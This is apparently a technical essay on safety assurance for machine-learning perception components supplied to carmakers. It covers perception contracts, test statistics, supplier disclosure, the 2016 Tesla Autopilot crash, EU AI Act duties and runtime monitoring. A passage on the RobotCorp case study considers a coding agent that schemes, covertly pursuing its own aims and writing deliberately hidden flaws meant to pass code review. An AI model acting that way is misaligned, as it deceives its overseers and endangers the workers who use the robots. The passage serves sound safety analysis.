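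MoSAFE requires that people can interpret the signals passed between components. If a driving system consists mostly of neural networks that pass internal numbers to one another, there may be no list of detected objects on which to set a limit. Even with such a list, the method only identifies the dangerous sequences, and the integrator still needs test data to find out how often the detector produces them.

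### The weakest assumption a controller needs

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automate a similar backward analysis in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They model the controller and the vehicle as a finite set of states, leave out the camera and the neural network, and use a program to calculate what the missing perception component must do to keep the modelled system safe. This requirement is called the "weakest" assumption because it forbids no more than necessary. The modelled system is safe if and only if the perception component satisfies it.

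An invented car shows how this works. It receives a report from its detector when it is 30, 20 and 10 metres from a pedestrian, and needs 15 metres to stop. A program could derive the assumption as follows:

1. It checks that the car stops in time if every report is correct. If the car doesn't, the controller is at fault and a better detector won't help.
2. It marks a collision as an error.
3. It works backwards and also marks every state from which no report can prevent the collision. A car still moving at full speed 10 metres from the pedestrian is in such a state.
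4. It forbids reports that lead to a marked state. A miss at 20 metres is therefore forbidden unless the car is already braking.

The weakest assumption that keeps the car safe is that the detector reports the pedestrian at 30 metres, 20 metres or both. Requiring it to report the pedestrian every time would also keep the car safe, but would rule out detectors that are good enough.

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a taxiway. The safety property is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. They report that the derived assumptions are small and understandable even when the network has many possible outputs.

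Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving a network and a camera satisfy the assumption in all conditions is infeasible. They suggest using the assumption to derive requirements for training and testing the network, and to monitor it during operation. The monitor usually has no access to the vehicle's true position, so they also derive a version of the assumption that uses only the network's estimates. This version is at least as strict, and often stricter. In the invented example, a monitor that can't distinguish a car 30 metres away from one 20 metres away has to react to the first miss. On a real road, it also couldn't distinguish a missed pedestrian from an empty street. The researchers therefore use data on the network's behaviour to estimate how often it would violate the assumption, so that developers can see how restrictive the monitor would be.

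An integrator can derive the assumption before choosing a supplier and without access to any supplier's network. A case study in *Pacti* does this with probabilities for an object detector at a pedestrian crossing. The tool calculates the detector's specification from a contract for the whole vehicle and one for its controller. The controller's contract relates the detector's rates of correct detection to the probability that the car behaves safely.

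### Describing what the model actually outputs

A perception contract combines what the vehicle can tolerate with a description of the model's real outputs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map $M$ from each true state of the vehicle to a set of possible outputs. Let $h(x, e)$ be the model's output in state $x$ and environment $e$, and let $R$ be a region of safe states. The contract has two conditions:

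- For every state in $R$ and every environment it covers, the actual output is in the set: $h(x, e) \in M(x)$.
- If the controller receives any output in $M(x)$, the vehicle stays within $R$.

Suppose a car is 20 centimetres to the left of its lane's centre, and the contract allows estimates between 5 and 35 centimetres to the left. The controller steers right for all of these estimates, so an error within the range does no harm. An estimate of 10 centimetres to the right would make the car steer left, further from the centre. If testing produces such an estimate, the supplier can't just widen the range to include it, because the second condition might then fail.

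*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that construct these contracts automatically. Its evaluation covers lane tracking for an electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. The paper reports that the contracts also generalised well to images collected while the systems were running. This is encouraging, but the first condition still depends on how well the collected images represent those the camera will produce later, whereas engineers can prove the second mathematically for a model of the vehicle.

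The method can also help define the operational design domain. Li, Ji and colleagues use a version of the contract for a vision-based landing system to find the environmental conditions, such as lighting, in which the aircraft remains stable. A supplier could use such a result to base a condition of use on the vehicle's behaviour rather than on a general impression that the model works "in good light".

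A contract that gives a set of permitted outputs for each state is less suitable for missed pedestrians. If the detector sometimes misses people at every distance, "no pedestrian" is a permitted output in every state. The contract then allows ten misses in a row, and no controller that relies on this detector alone can guarantee that the vehicle will stop. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the set with a probability distribution over outputs for each state, which makes it possible to calculate the probability of a system failure. However, if the state contains only position and speed, and the calculation draws each output separately, it again implicitly treats misses as independent. The state would also have to include whatever makes a miss persist, such as the pedestrian's dark coat.

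### A separate guarantee for each situation

In the invented detector, 0.1% of pedestrians are missed in all ten frames. Suppose that this rate is 0.05% by day and 0.55% at night, and that the supplier did 10% of its testing at night:

$$0.9 \times 0.05\% + 0.1 \times 0.55\% = 0.1\%.$$

An integrator whose cars meet 40% of pedestrians at night gets a different result from the same detector:

$$0.6 \times 0.05\% + 0.4 \times 0.55\% = 0.25\%.$$

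This is 2.5 times the supplier's figure. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe software reliability as a "user-centred" property for this reason. Their reliability estimates for classifiers explicitly include the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, as well as evidence of whether small changes to an input alter the model's answer.

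In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give a component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as fog at dawn. Each guarantee states how likely the component is to work properly in that situation, and the assumptions in the component's contract state how likely the situation is. Engineers can combine the assumptions and guarantees into one overall figure for a particular fleet and update both as they collect more data.

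The method also records how much evidence supports each guarantee. For $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the study's default settings give

$$E = \frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r + s + 2},$$

where $E$ is the expected success rate and $u$ is a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulates.

Herd and colleagues first ran a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen themselves. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the chosen rates, and rare situations had wider ranges of uncertainty. This mostly confirms that the method works when its assumptions are true. They then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 driving images from a public dataset called BDD100K. For people, the results included:

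| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall 65.3% does not show how poor the result in fog was. That result comes from only 22 people, so the true share could be well above or below 25%, but it should be enough for an integrator to avoid fog or ask for more data. When the researchers combined the separate guarantees for people, they got the same 65.3% with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. The combined figure accounts for the lack of data in some situations and for uncertainty about how often they occur.

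With very little data, the starting assumption has a large effect on the estimate. The dataset contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected success rate $E$ of 33%, with an uncertainty $u$ of 0.67. This is better than concluding from one truck that the detector never works in such conditions, but the 33% carries almost no information, so an integrator should look at $u$ before $E$.

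Dividing the data into more situations makes this problem worse, because many would contain hardly any test images. But Herd and colleagues point out that using too few situations can hide groups such as people in dark clothing at night.

The study also proposes using one component's guarantees as evidence for the next component's assumptions. For example, the assumption for a braking function might be that the invented detector misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians in all ten frames. The detector's guarantee would satisfy this assumption by day, at 0.05%, but not at night, at 0.55%. The integrator could then restrict the function to daytime or add another sensor. This is still a proposal, because the study evaluates a single component and leaves the connection between components to future work.

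The connection would also require both contracts to describe the same quantity. The YOLOv12 study counts every person in every image separately, and gives a distant, mostly hidden person the same weight as someone directly in front of the car. The safety of a braking function depends on how often the detector misses a person for the entire time available for braking, which can't be calculated from the 65.3%.

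### What the supplier has to report

A supplier should count encounters as well as frames. An encounter starts when a pedestrian comes into range and ends when the pedestrian goes out of range or the car passes. Ten thousand frames from 50 encounters provide only 50 chances to observe a persistent miss, and fewer if the same actor in the same jacket appears in several of them.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is missed in all ten frames, the supplier needs about 2,995 independent encounters without such a miss. This is the same calculation as for the dangerous results of DUST-EXPERT. A detector whose true rate of such misses is 1 in 1,000 would pass this test only about one time in twenty. Even one with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. To allow one such miss and still support the same claim, the supplier needs about 4,740 encounters.

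The mix of conditions also matters. If 10% of the 2,995 encounters took place at night, a perfect result in those 300 or so only shows that the night-time failure rate is below about 1%. The supplier's overall claim of 1 in 1,000 would therefore be of little use to an integrator who is mainly worried about night driving.

The supplier also doesn't know how many misses a customer's car can tolerate. The invented car needs one detection in ten frames, whereas the hazardous pattern in the ISCaP study was 14 misses in 55. The supplier can handle this by reporting runs of several lengths. For the invented detector, the results of a larger test might look like this:

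| Longest run of misses in the encounter | Day (18,000 encounters) | Night (2,000 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 frames | 90 | 60 |
| At least 10 frames | 9 | 11 |
| At least 15 frames | 4 | 7 |

The row for ten frames gives rates of 0.05% and 0.55%. An integrator whose brakes and tracker allow 15 frames can use the last row of the table. For patterns with scattered misses, such as 14 in 55, the integrator needs the frame-by-frame results of each encounter. A supplier can provide these without revealing its network or training data.

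Along with the table, the supplier should state:

- the number of frames per second, and the distances at which an encounter starts and ends;
- how it chose the encounters, and how many different people and places they include;
- the share of encounters in each situation, and how it defined the situations;
- which other errors it counted, such as wrong distances.

The integrator supplies the remaining figures. Suppose drivers in its fleet fail to brake for a pedestrian once in 20,000 hours of driving, and 40% of these cases occur at night. If the miss rate across all these cases is 0.25%, the detector would miss the pedestrian in all ten frames about once in 8 million hours. Using the supplier's average of 0.1% would have given an estimate of once in 20 million hours.

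The counts in the table also show how uncertain this estimate is. Nine persistent misses in 18,000 daytime encounters give an upper limit of about 0.09% at 95% confidence, and 11 in 2,000 at night give about 0.9%. With these limits, the combined rate could be as high as 0.42%, or one such failure in about 4.8 million hours. Most of the increase over the estimate comes from the night-time figure, so the integrator should ask the supplier for more night-time encounters first.

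## What changes when the model comes from another company?

A carmaker that develops its own pedestrian detector can look up which recordings its engineers used for training, who labelled them and how many earlier versions failed the tests. A carmaker that buys the same detector usually gets only the finished network, a safety manual and a table of results. If the table shows 11 long runs of misses in 2,000 night-time encounters, the buyer can ask the supplier to test more encounters, but it can't check whether the supplier chose the 2,000 fairly.

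### What the integrator usually cannot see

Without knowing the training data, a carmaker may misread its own tests. Suppose it buys 5,000 recorded encounters from a data company, and the same company has already sold 3,000 of them to the detector's supplier for training. If the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians from its training data and 4% of all others, the test gives

$$0.6 \times 0.5\% + 0.4 \times 4\% = 1.9\%,$$

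which is less than half the rate the carmaker's customers will experience. Nothing in the result would reveal the overlap.

Labelling rules can hide a failure from the supplier as well. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) found that annotation projects can leave it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If a supplier's annotators label construction workers as "other", the supplier's own test will count every failure to detect one as correct.

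The number of failed versions affects how much a successful test proves. Even the test of 2,995 encounters described earlier, at 95% confidence, passes about one in twenty detectors that persistently miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the supplier trains 14 versions that are all this poor and tests each on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%.$$

The supplier could then sell the lucky version with an accurate test report. The "95% confidence" would give very little assurance, but a buyer who didn't know about the 13 other versions would have no reason to doubt it.

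### Why suppliers withhold it

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed carmakers and suppliers in Sweden for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023). A safety engineer told them that a customer normally sees a supplier's development details only in joint reviews on site, "because it's IP basically". Labelled data are expensive, so a competitor who obtained them could train a similar detector for much less. A list of failed tests would probably interest a competitor's sales team, or a lawyer after an accident.

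Carmakers have legal reasons to press for the same information. One told Heyn and colleagues that it must prove due diligence and can't simply believe a supplier who says the product will work. In case of litigation, it wants to know which data the supplier used.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't have the information either. Many companies outsource annotation and have to judge the labels by what the annotation company tells them about its process. Saeeda and colleagues heard of requirements that changed mid-project without updated documentation, and of guidelines without version control. In one project, the company halved its manual checks to save money, and wrong labels remained in the unchecked data. A buyer who asks which rules applied to a two-year-old batch of images may find that nobody kept the rules.

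### What carmakers and suppliers report about specifications

Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. The 19 participants came from three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company. Twenty-five people from industry, including five of the interviewees, then discussed the findings in a workshop. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues used the same interviews in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) to study how companies write requirements.

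One engineer described customers who ask for a system that never misses a pedestrian. He breaks this down into requirements that each component can meet. Another participant gave the example of a limit of one collision with an object per billion hours, which engineers can divide among the parts of the system. Requirements for the data and the labels are harder to set. A participant who works with system requirements could estimate how accurate a component had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software works. When a carmaker buys the component, the people who know how its software works are at another company.

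A contract can state precise requirements and still be impossible to fulfil. A participant who receives data from clients told Habibullah and colleagues that some clients send very well-written requirements and then send data that nobody could use to meet them.

The companies also lack agreed measures of data quality. One participant asked how anyone could tell whether a dataset included enough children and enough variety among them. A participant on the supplier side said that carmakers press for better-defined quality metrics but suppliers find them hard to devise. A carmaker that obtained every training image could therefore still have no accepted way to decide whether the images were good enough.

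Participants worried more about whether labels were consistent than whether they were precise. A rectangle two pixels too wide matters less than an object labelled "van" in one image and "truck" in the next, which happens when hundreds of annotators read the instructions differently. In the workshop's vote on annotation problems, consistency came first with 16% of the 31 votes, or about five, and pixel precision got none. With so few votes, the interviews are better evidence for this than the ranking.

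Participants told Heyn and colleagues that the operational design domain is not entirely known at the start, and that the companies discover it together by testing the function and adding limits until the remaining problems are acceptable. This is awkward for out-of-context development, because the supplier has to write down the domain before it has a customer. Heyn and colleagues recommend development partnerships for such software instead of the conventional purchasing process. One carmaker had already chosen its supplier partly because the two could discuss changes without starting a commercial negotiation each time, even though other suppliers might have been cheaper or more accurate.

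In a partnership, the supplier works in the context of a particular customer's system, which gives up much of the saving from selling one product to forty customers. A large carmaker may be able to insist on a partnership, but a small van maker probably can't.

Five companies from one country are a small sample, and only one of them was a perception supplier. Saeeda and colleagues later found similar problems in 19 interviews with 20 people, held between September 2024 and February 2025. Their participants came from one carmaker, five suppliers and four research organisations in several European countries. They group the problems into rare cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and lack of resources. The two studies share some researchers, so they aren't fully independent. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023)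 reports similar difficulties from ten interviews that also covered telecommunications, and lists 17 underlying challenges. Although interviews can show that engineers find specifications difficult, we can't use them to estimate how many accidents better specifications would prevent.

### How to proceed without seeing everything

An integrator can ask the supplier for the evidence, have a third party examine it, test the model directly, or design the system to depend less on the model. These approaches support different claims, and most projects will need more than one.

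| Approach | What it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under contract | How the supplier chose and labelled its data, and how many versions failed | Whether the data are varied enough, and anything nobody recorded |
| Independent assessor | That the evidence exists and matches the supplier's claims | Whether the claims fit this vehicle |
| The integrator's own tests | Error rates with its own camera, on its own roads | Very rare errors, and the causes of any errors |
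| An architecture that relies less on the model | A weaker requirement on the model | Whether the other parts fail at the same moments |

Disclosure under contract works best if the companies agree on it before the purchase, for example in the development interface agreement. The carmaker should ask for specific records, such as the dated labelling rules and the result of every test of a version that the supplier considered selling, because a promise of "full transparency" is hard to enforce. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), which covers protection against attacks, describes a company that sometimes asks suppliers for safety cases and checks whether their claims align with its own. An interviewee there wanted both sides to use an exchangeable format, since arguments in different formats are hard to compare.

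**An independent assessor** can make checks that neither company could make alone. It can compare the supplier's list of training recordings with the carmaker's list of test recordings and find the 3,000 shared encounters, without showing either company the other's list. It can also count the failed versions. But like the certificates that Bergenhem and colleagues proposed, the assessment applies only to the car the supplier assumed.

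**The integrator's own tests** avoid this problem because they use the real camera, car and roads. They also avoid overlapping data if the carmaker records new encounters. But cost limits how many encounters the carmaker can stage. If it can afford 300 and sees no persistent miss, it has shown with 95% confidence only that the rate of such misses is below about 1%. If the tests reveal a weakness, such as missed road workers, the carmaker can't tell without the supplier's help whether the cause is the labels, the training data or the output threshold.

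This small test can be enough if the architecture relies less on the model. A participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues described getting reasonable requirements for each component by running several algorithms in parallel on different sensors, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

Suppose a fleet's drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian once in 20,000 hours, and the carmaker allows one collision from this cause in a billion hours. The system may then miss 1 in 50,000 of these pedestrians. To show this for a camera detector alone, with 95% confidence, the carmaker would need about 150,000 encounters without a miss. If a radar system misses only 1 pedestrian in 500, and does so independently of the camera, the camera detector may miss 1 in 100:

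$$\frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

For this, 299 encounters are enough.

The argument now depends mainly on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If both have difficulty detecting small children, the radar might miss 1 in 20 of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The system would then miss 1 in 2,000 pedestrians, or one every 40 million hours, which is 25 times the limit. The carmaker has to measure how often the radar fails when the camera fails, but a good camera detector misses few pedestrians, so there are few cases to measure.

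Buying two camera detectors from different suppliers gives even weaker protection. Both suppliers may have trained on the same public images or used the same annotation company, and the carmaker usually can't find out. Without that information, it lacks evidence that the detectors fail independently.

### The 2016 Tesla crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour on a highway near Williston, Florida, hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The car went under the trailer, the impact sheared off its roof, and the driver died. According to a 2017 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's package for keeping the car's speed and lane. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and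 detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The car gave no collision warning and didn't brake, and its data contained no sign that it had identified the truck.

Mobileye, an Israeli collision-detection company, was one of Tesla's main suppliers for Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* reproduces both companies' statements after the crash. Mobileye said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was designed specifically to avoid rear-end collisions. The crash involved a vehicle crossing from the side, "which current-generation AEB systems are not designed to actuate upon". Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018.

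Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house from dozens of internal and external components. Since January 2016, the car had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the view of the ground ahead, if the radar confirmed it. In this case, according to Tesla, the trailer's high white side and a radar signal like that of an overhead sign had kept the car from braking.

The two companies were therefore describing different functions. Mobileye intended its system to brake for vehicles ahead in the same lane, while Tesla had built a broader function on some of the same sensor data. Mobileye's evidence for rear-end collisions couldn't support that broader function, so Tesla had to provide its own. Each company lacked information from the other. Mobileye said after the crash that it didn't know whether Tesla had modified the system.

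Tesla had an intended use for the whole car, but according to NTSB, the driver could use Autopilot on roads for which it was not intended. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, where a truck would hardly ever turn across the lanes. The crash happened on a road with a central median but with ordinary junctions. The car's software classed this road as a "preferred roadway" and would have permitted up to 90 miles per hour.

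If a supplier's safety manual contained the assumption "the driver uses this function only on suitable roads", the integrator could claim to meet it by printing a warning. A better version would be "the vehicle shall prevent activation on any road where other traffic can cross its path", which an engineer could check with map data. The NTSB describes a similar solution, in which the manufacturer defines suitable roads and designs the car so that drivers can't activate the function elsewhere.

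However, the whole industry shared the limit involved in the crash, and the supplier had not kept it secret. In January 2017, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2017), closed an investigation that covered 43,781 Teslas without finding a defect. According to NTSB, the regulator had asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none had designed its emergency braking for crossing vehicles. In track tests, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to such vehicles. Better documents from Mobileye would therefore probably have changed little.

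The NTSB also attributes the crash mostly to people: the truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's warnings. The two drivers might have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

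Mobileye broke with Tesla that July. Fortune (2016) reports that Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, had reservations about Tesla's mixed messages, which praised Autopilot's abilities while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla said the split happened because Mobileye couldn't keep up with Tesla's product changes. Tromans (2016), in *Autopilot supplier criticises Tesla for “pushing the envelope on safety”*, reports that Shashua also said Autopilot was "not designed to cover all possible crash situations in a safe manner". A supplier that disagrees with how a customer uses its component can do little more than end the relationship and criticise the use publicly, unless the contract makes the assumptions of use binding.

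NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway, and this crash also killed the car's driver.

### General-purpose models as components

A detector's supplier expects it to be used in a car. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini, sells the same model for writing letters, answering customers and programming machines. A company that builds such a model into a safety-related product or process therefore has even less information to rely on than a carmaker that buys a detector.

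*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people, which requires the risk of physical injury to be very low and losses from faulty code to stay below 10 million dollars. The team had to examine what new things could go wrong, either through mistakes or through scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues its own aims.

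The team chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model is not capable of harmful scheming. They tried to use this as a supplier's component safety case, but found serious concerns about its relevance to RobotCorp and objections that RobotCorp could not resolve. They then limited the agent to product development and enlarged the system under assessment to include the company's development process and the robots' surroundings, which gave them more places to add controls.

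Even so, RobotCorp did not decide to deploy the agent. The team instead asked whether the company should invest in further controls and evidence. It had little evidence that the new controls would work, and the exercise was a 12-week role-play, so it shows how such an argument might develop rather than how safe a coding agent is.

RobotCorp's controls can compensate for a lack of knowledge about the model only if they work against the failures the model might produce. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 changes to the code each month, 1 in 500 contains a dangerous mistake, and reviews and tests catch 95% of these. One dangerous mistake then gets through every five months on average. But if the company measured the 95% on its own programmers' mistakes, the figure is only a guess for an agent's mistakes and is no guide to flaws that a scheming agent wrote to pass review. Without a supported claim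 about the model, RobotCorp has to show that its reviewers can find deliberately hidden flaws, which is much harder.

Removing the agent after an incident might not be enough either. Barrett and colleagues list one of the timing problems with this response as code that has already shipped in products. For example, a flaw in the braking software of a robot at a customer's factory remains after RobotCorp switches off the agent.

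Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases for general-purpose models, but that developers do not currently provide them. Developers do publish system cards, which describe a model and report the results of safety tests, and a few have published safety arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a full argument for one of the most capable models could contain. Even a good document of this kind would not be a safety manual, as a comparison with RobotCorp's needs shows.

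| | Sketch by Buhl and colleagues | What RobotCorp needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed use | Anyone with a free account can use the model for open-ended tasks | One agent, with known tools and permissions, writes robot software |
| Objective | An event with at least 1,000 deaths has a probability below 1 in 10 million per year | A very low risk of injuring one worker |
| Argument | The model lacks certain dangerous capabilities | Dangerous code does not reach a robot |
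| Validity | Until capabilities grow beyond a stated margin | For the exact model and configuration in use |

A model could easily meet the first objective and still write code that breaks somebody's arm, because the sketch deals with catastrophic risks. Buhl and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that build products on such models from their definition of a frontier AI developer.

An integrator can still use system cards to identify the tested version, rule out some candidates and get an idea of which failures to look for. But the results come from the developer's own tests and settings. RobotCorp creates a configuration that the developer probably never tested when it adds its instructions, connects the agent to its code and lets the agent run programs. RobotCorp can assess that configuration itself, but only from the behaviour it observes and the strength of its controls. That evidence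 does not support claims about how the developer trained the model or how the model would behave in situations RobotCorp never tried.

Even without knowing every customer, the developer could help by publishing an out-of-context assessment for a narrower assumed use, such as a coding agent that can propose changes but not approve them. Each customer could then compare its configuration with the assumed one, much as a carmaker does with a motor driver.

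### What EU law requires suppliers to share

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this exchange a legal duty. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 25 requires the provider and any company that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The article also protects trade secrets, so a supplier can still resist handing over its training data.

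Article 53 covers general-purpose models, whether or not the final product is high-risk. The model's provider must maintain documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the formats of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't list failure rates or unsuccessful tests. Open-source models are exempt if their parameters and certain other details are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

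The two articles apply from different dates. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. These dates follow an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

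Most of this doesn't apply to the pedestrian detector. Article 2 of the Act exempts high-risk AI in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules from nearly all the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore can't rely on Article 25 to obtain a supplier's labelling rules and has to negotiate for them. If it builds a general-purpose model into a car, Article 53 should still entitle it to the model's documentation, because the duty to supply that documentation falls on the model's provider, not on the vehicle.

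## How are the assumptions kept true after integration?

Even if a carmaker checks every assumption in a detector's safety manual before it sells the first car, some of them may be false a year later. A workshop might replace a windscreen and leave the camera tilted by half a degree, an update might change the camera's noise reduction, or customers might drive at night far more than expected. The carmaker needs more than one method to notice all of these changes.

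### Checked once, monitored or sampled

The table sorts some assumptions about the invented pedestrian detector by how an integrator can check them.

| Assumption | How to check it | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| The camera and processor are the named models | Once for each vehicle type | A workshop fits a different camera |
| The network, threshold and image settings match the tested ones | At every start, with a checksum | An update changes a file that the checksum doesn't cover |
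| The camera's tilt is known to within 0.1 degrees | Continuously | The tilt sensor drifts |
| The car is in daylight or on a lit street, in light rain at most | Continuously, with light and rain sensors | The sensors respond late |
| The fleet meets 10% of its pedestrians at night | By sampling trips | Customers' habits change |
| The camera and the radar rarely miss the same pedestrian | By labelling a sample of recordings | The sample contains too few such cases |

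The last row is the hardest because a pedestrian whom both sensors miss does not appear in the car's list of objects. Somebody has to look through the recordings to find these cases.

Continuous checks are difficult in their own way because a car often has no sensor for the condition in the manual. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. It uses the rain sensor of its automatic wipers and treats their switch to rapid wiping as the limit. The wipers switch before the rain reaches the real limit, so the error is on the safe side. Sensors also age and respond late, which is another reason for a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour might use 12 as its working limit. A limit can also depend on many conditions in combination, and tests can only sample those combinations.

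### Conditional safety certificates

Conditions change constantly, and a vehicle that shut down at every change would be useless. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which let a component offer a weaker guarantee when the conditions for a stronger one no longer hold. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) describes them for machines that are first connected in the field, such as a tractor and a baler from different makers. No integrator has assessed that combination, so the machines must determine at run time what they can guarantee together.

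Safety experts write and assess each certificate in advance. It lists several guarantees in order of preference, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands that another component must meet. Others are "runtime evidences", which are checks the system runs itself, such as whether a safety function still works. An invariant is a condition that must hold for every guarantee except the default one, which always applies and may provide no assurance.

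Suppose a driverless shuttle has the invented detector and a speed controller. The detector's invariant is that its checksum is correct and the camera's tilt is known. The percentages below are the shares of pedestrians that the detector misses in all ten frames.

| Component | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, first choice | At most 0.05% missed | Daylight, light rain at most |
| Detector, second choice | At most 0.55% missed | Lit street, light rain at most |
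| Detector, default | None | None |
| Speed controller, first choice | Safe driving at up to 50 km/h | Detector misses at most 0.2% |
| Speed controller, second choice | Safe driving at up to 20 km/h | Detector misses at most 1% |
| Speed controller, default | The shuttle stops | None |

The evaluation starts with the detector, the component that depends on no other. The system checks the invariant, then tries the guarantees from the top and passes along the first one whose conditions hold. At noon that is 0.05%, so the shuttle may drive at 50 kilometres per hour. At dusk, the light sensor's reading falls below the daylight level and the detector can guarantee only 0.55%. The controller's first demand is not met but its second is, so the shuttle slows to 20 kilometres per hour. In heavy rain, or if the tilt is unknown, the detector has only its default guarantee and the shuttle stops.

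Slowing from 50 to 20 kilometres per hour at a comfortable 1 metre per second squared takes about 8 seconds, so the experts have to set the daylight level high enough that the 0.05% figure still holds during that time.

In Trapp's example, a round baler controls the tractor that pulls it. One way for the baler to qualify for its best guarantee is to have safe handling of the steering and speed commands, and a check that the function preventing operation at a standstill still works. The baler gives no safety guarantee unless an invariant also holds, which includes a self-test and compliance with ISOBUS, the standard for connecting farm machines.

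Some runtime evidence concerns several components together. If two sensors are supposed to back each other up, the system can list everything each one depends on and compare the lists. Both lists would include a shared power supply, but not shared training images, because the images aren't a service that either sensor uses while the vehicle is driving.

Trapp limits what the machines decide for themselves. Experts have to assess every variant beforehand, and machines that don't follow a common standard can't use the method together. The conditions can also only be true or false, whereas CUBICS, which Trapp later co-wrote, uses probabilities. More seriously, the selection can't correct a wrong guarantee. For example, if the detector actually misses 0.3% of pedestrians in daylight, contrary to its guarantee, every check still passes and the shuttle drives at 50.

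### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect when a claim is wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measured value violates the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to correct the safety argument.

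For the shuttle, the claim could be that the detector misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians in all ten frames. The measurement could be the share of pedestrians whom a laser scanner finds and the detector never reports. A supplier can suggest this measurement, but only the integrator can set the threshold, which depends on the vehicle's other sensors. An integrator can also monitor an assumption with an indicator, such as the share of pedestrians that the fleet meets at night.

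An indicator differs from a monitor that makes one vehicle stop because, as Koopman and Kane point out, some violations are visible only across a whole fleet. They give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given kind per 100 million kilometres, so a single incident may be within the limit.

The threshold is hard to choose. A fleet with exactly the permitted rate has a 63% chance of at least one incident in 100 million kilometres, so a threshold of one incident would usually reject a true claim. With a threshold of four, the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim falls to 2%, but a fleet with twice the permitted rate would reach the threshold only 14% of the time. For rare events, crossing the threshold is therefore strong evidence against the claim, but staying below it proves very little. Missed detections are much more common than collisions, so an indicator based on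 them can produce a result years earlier.

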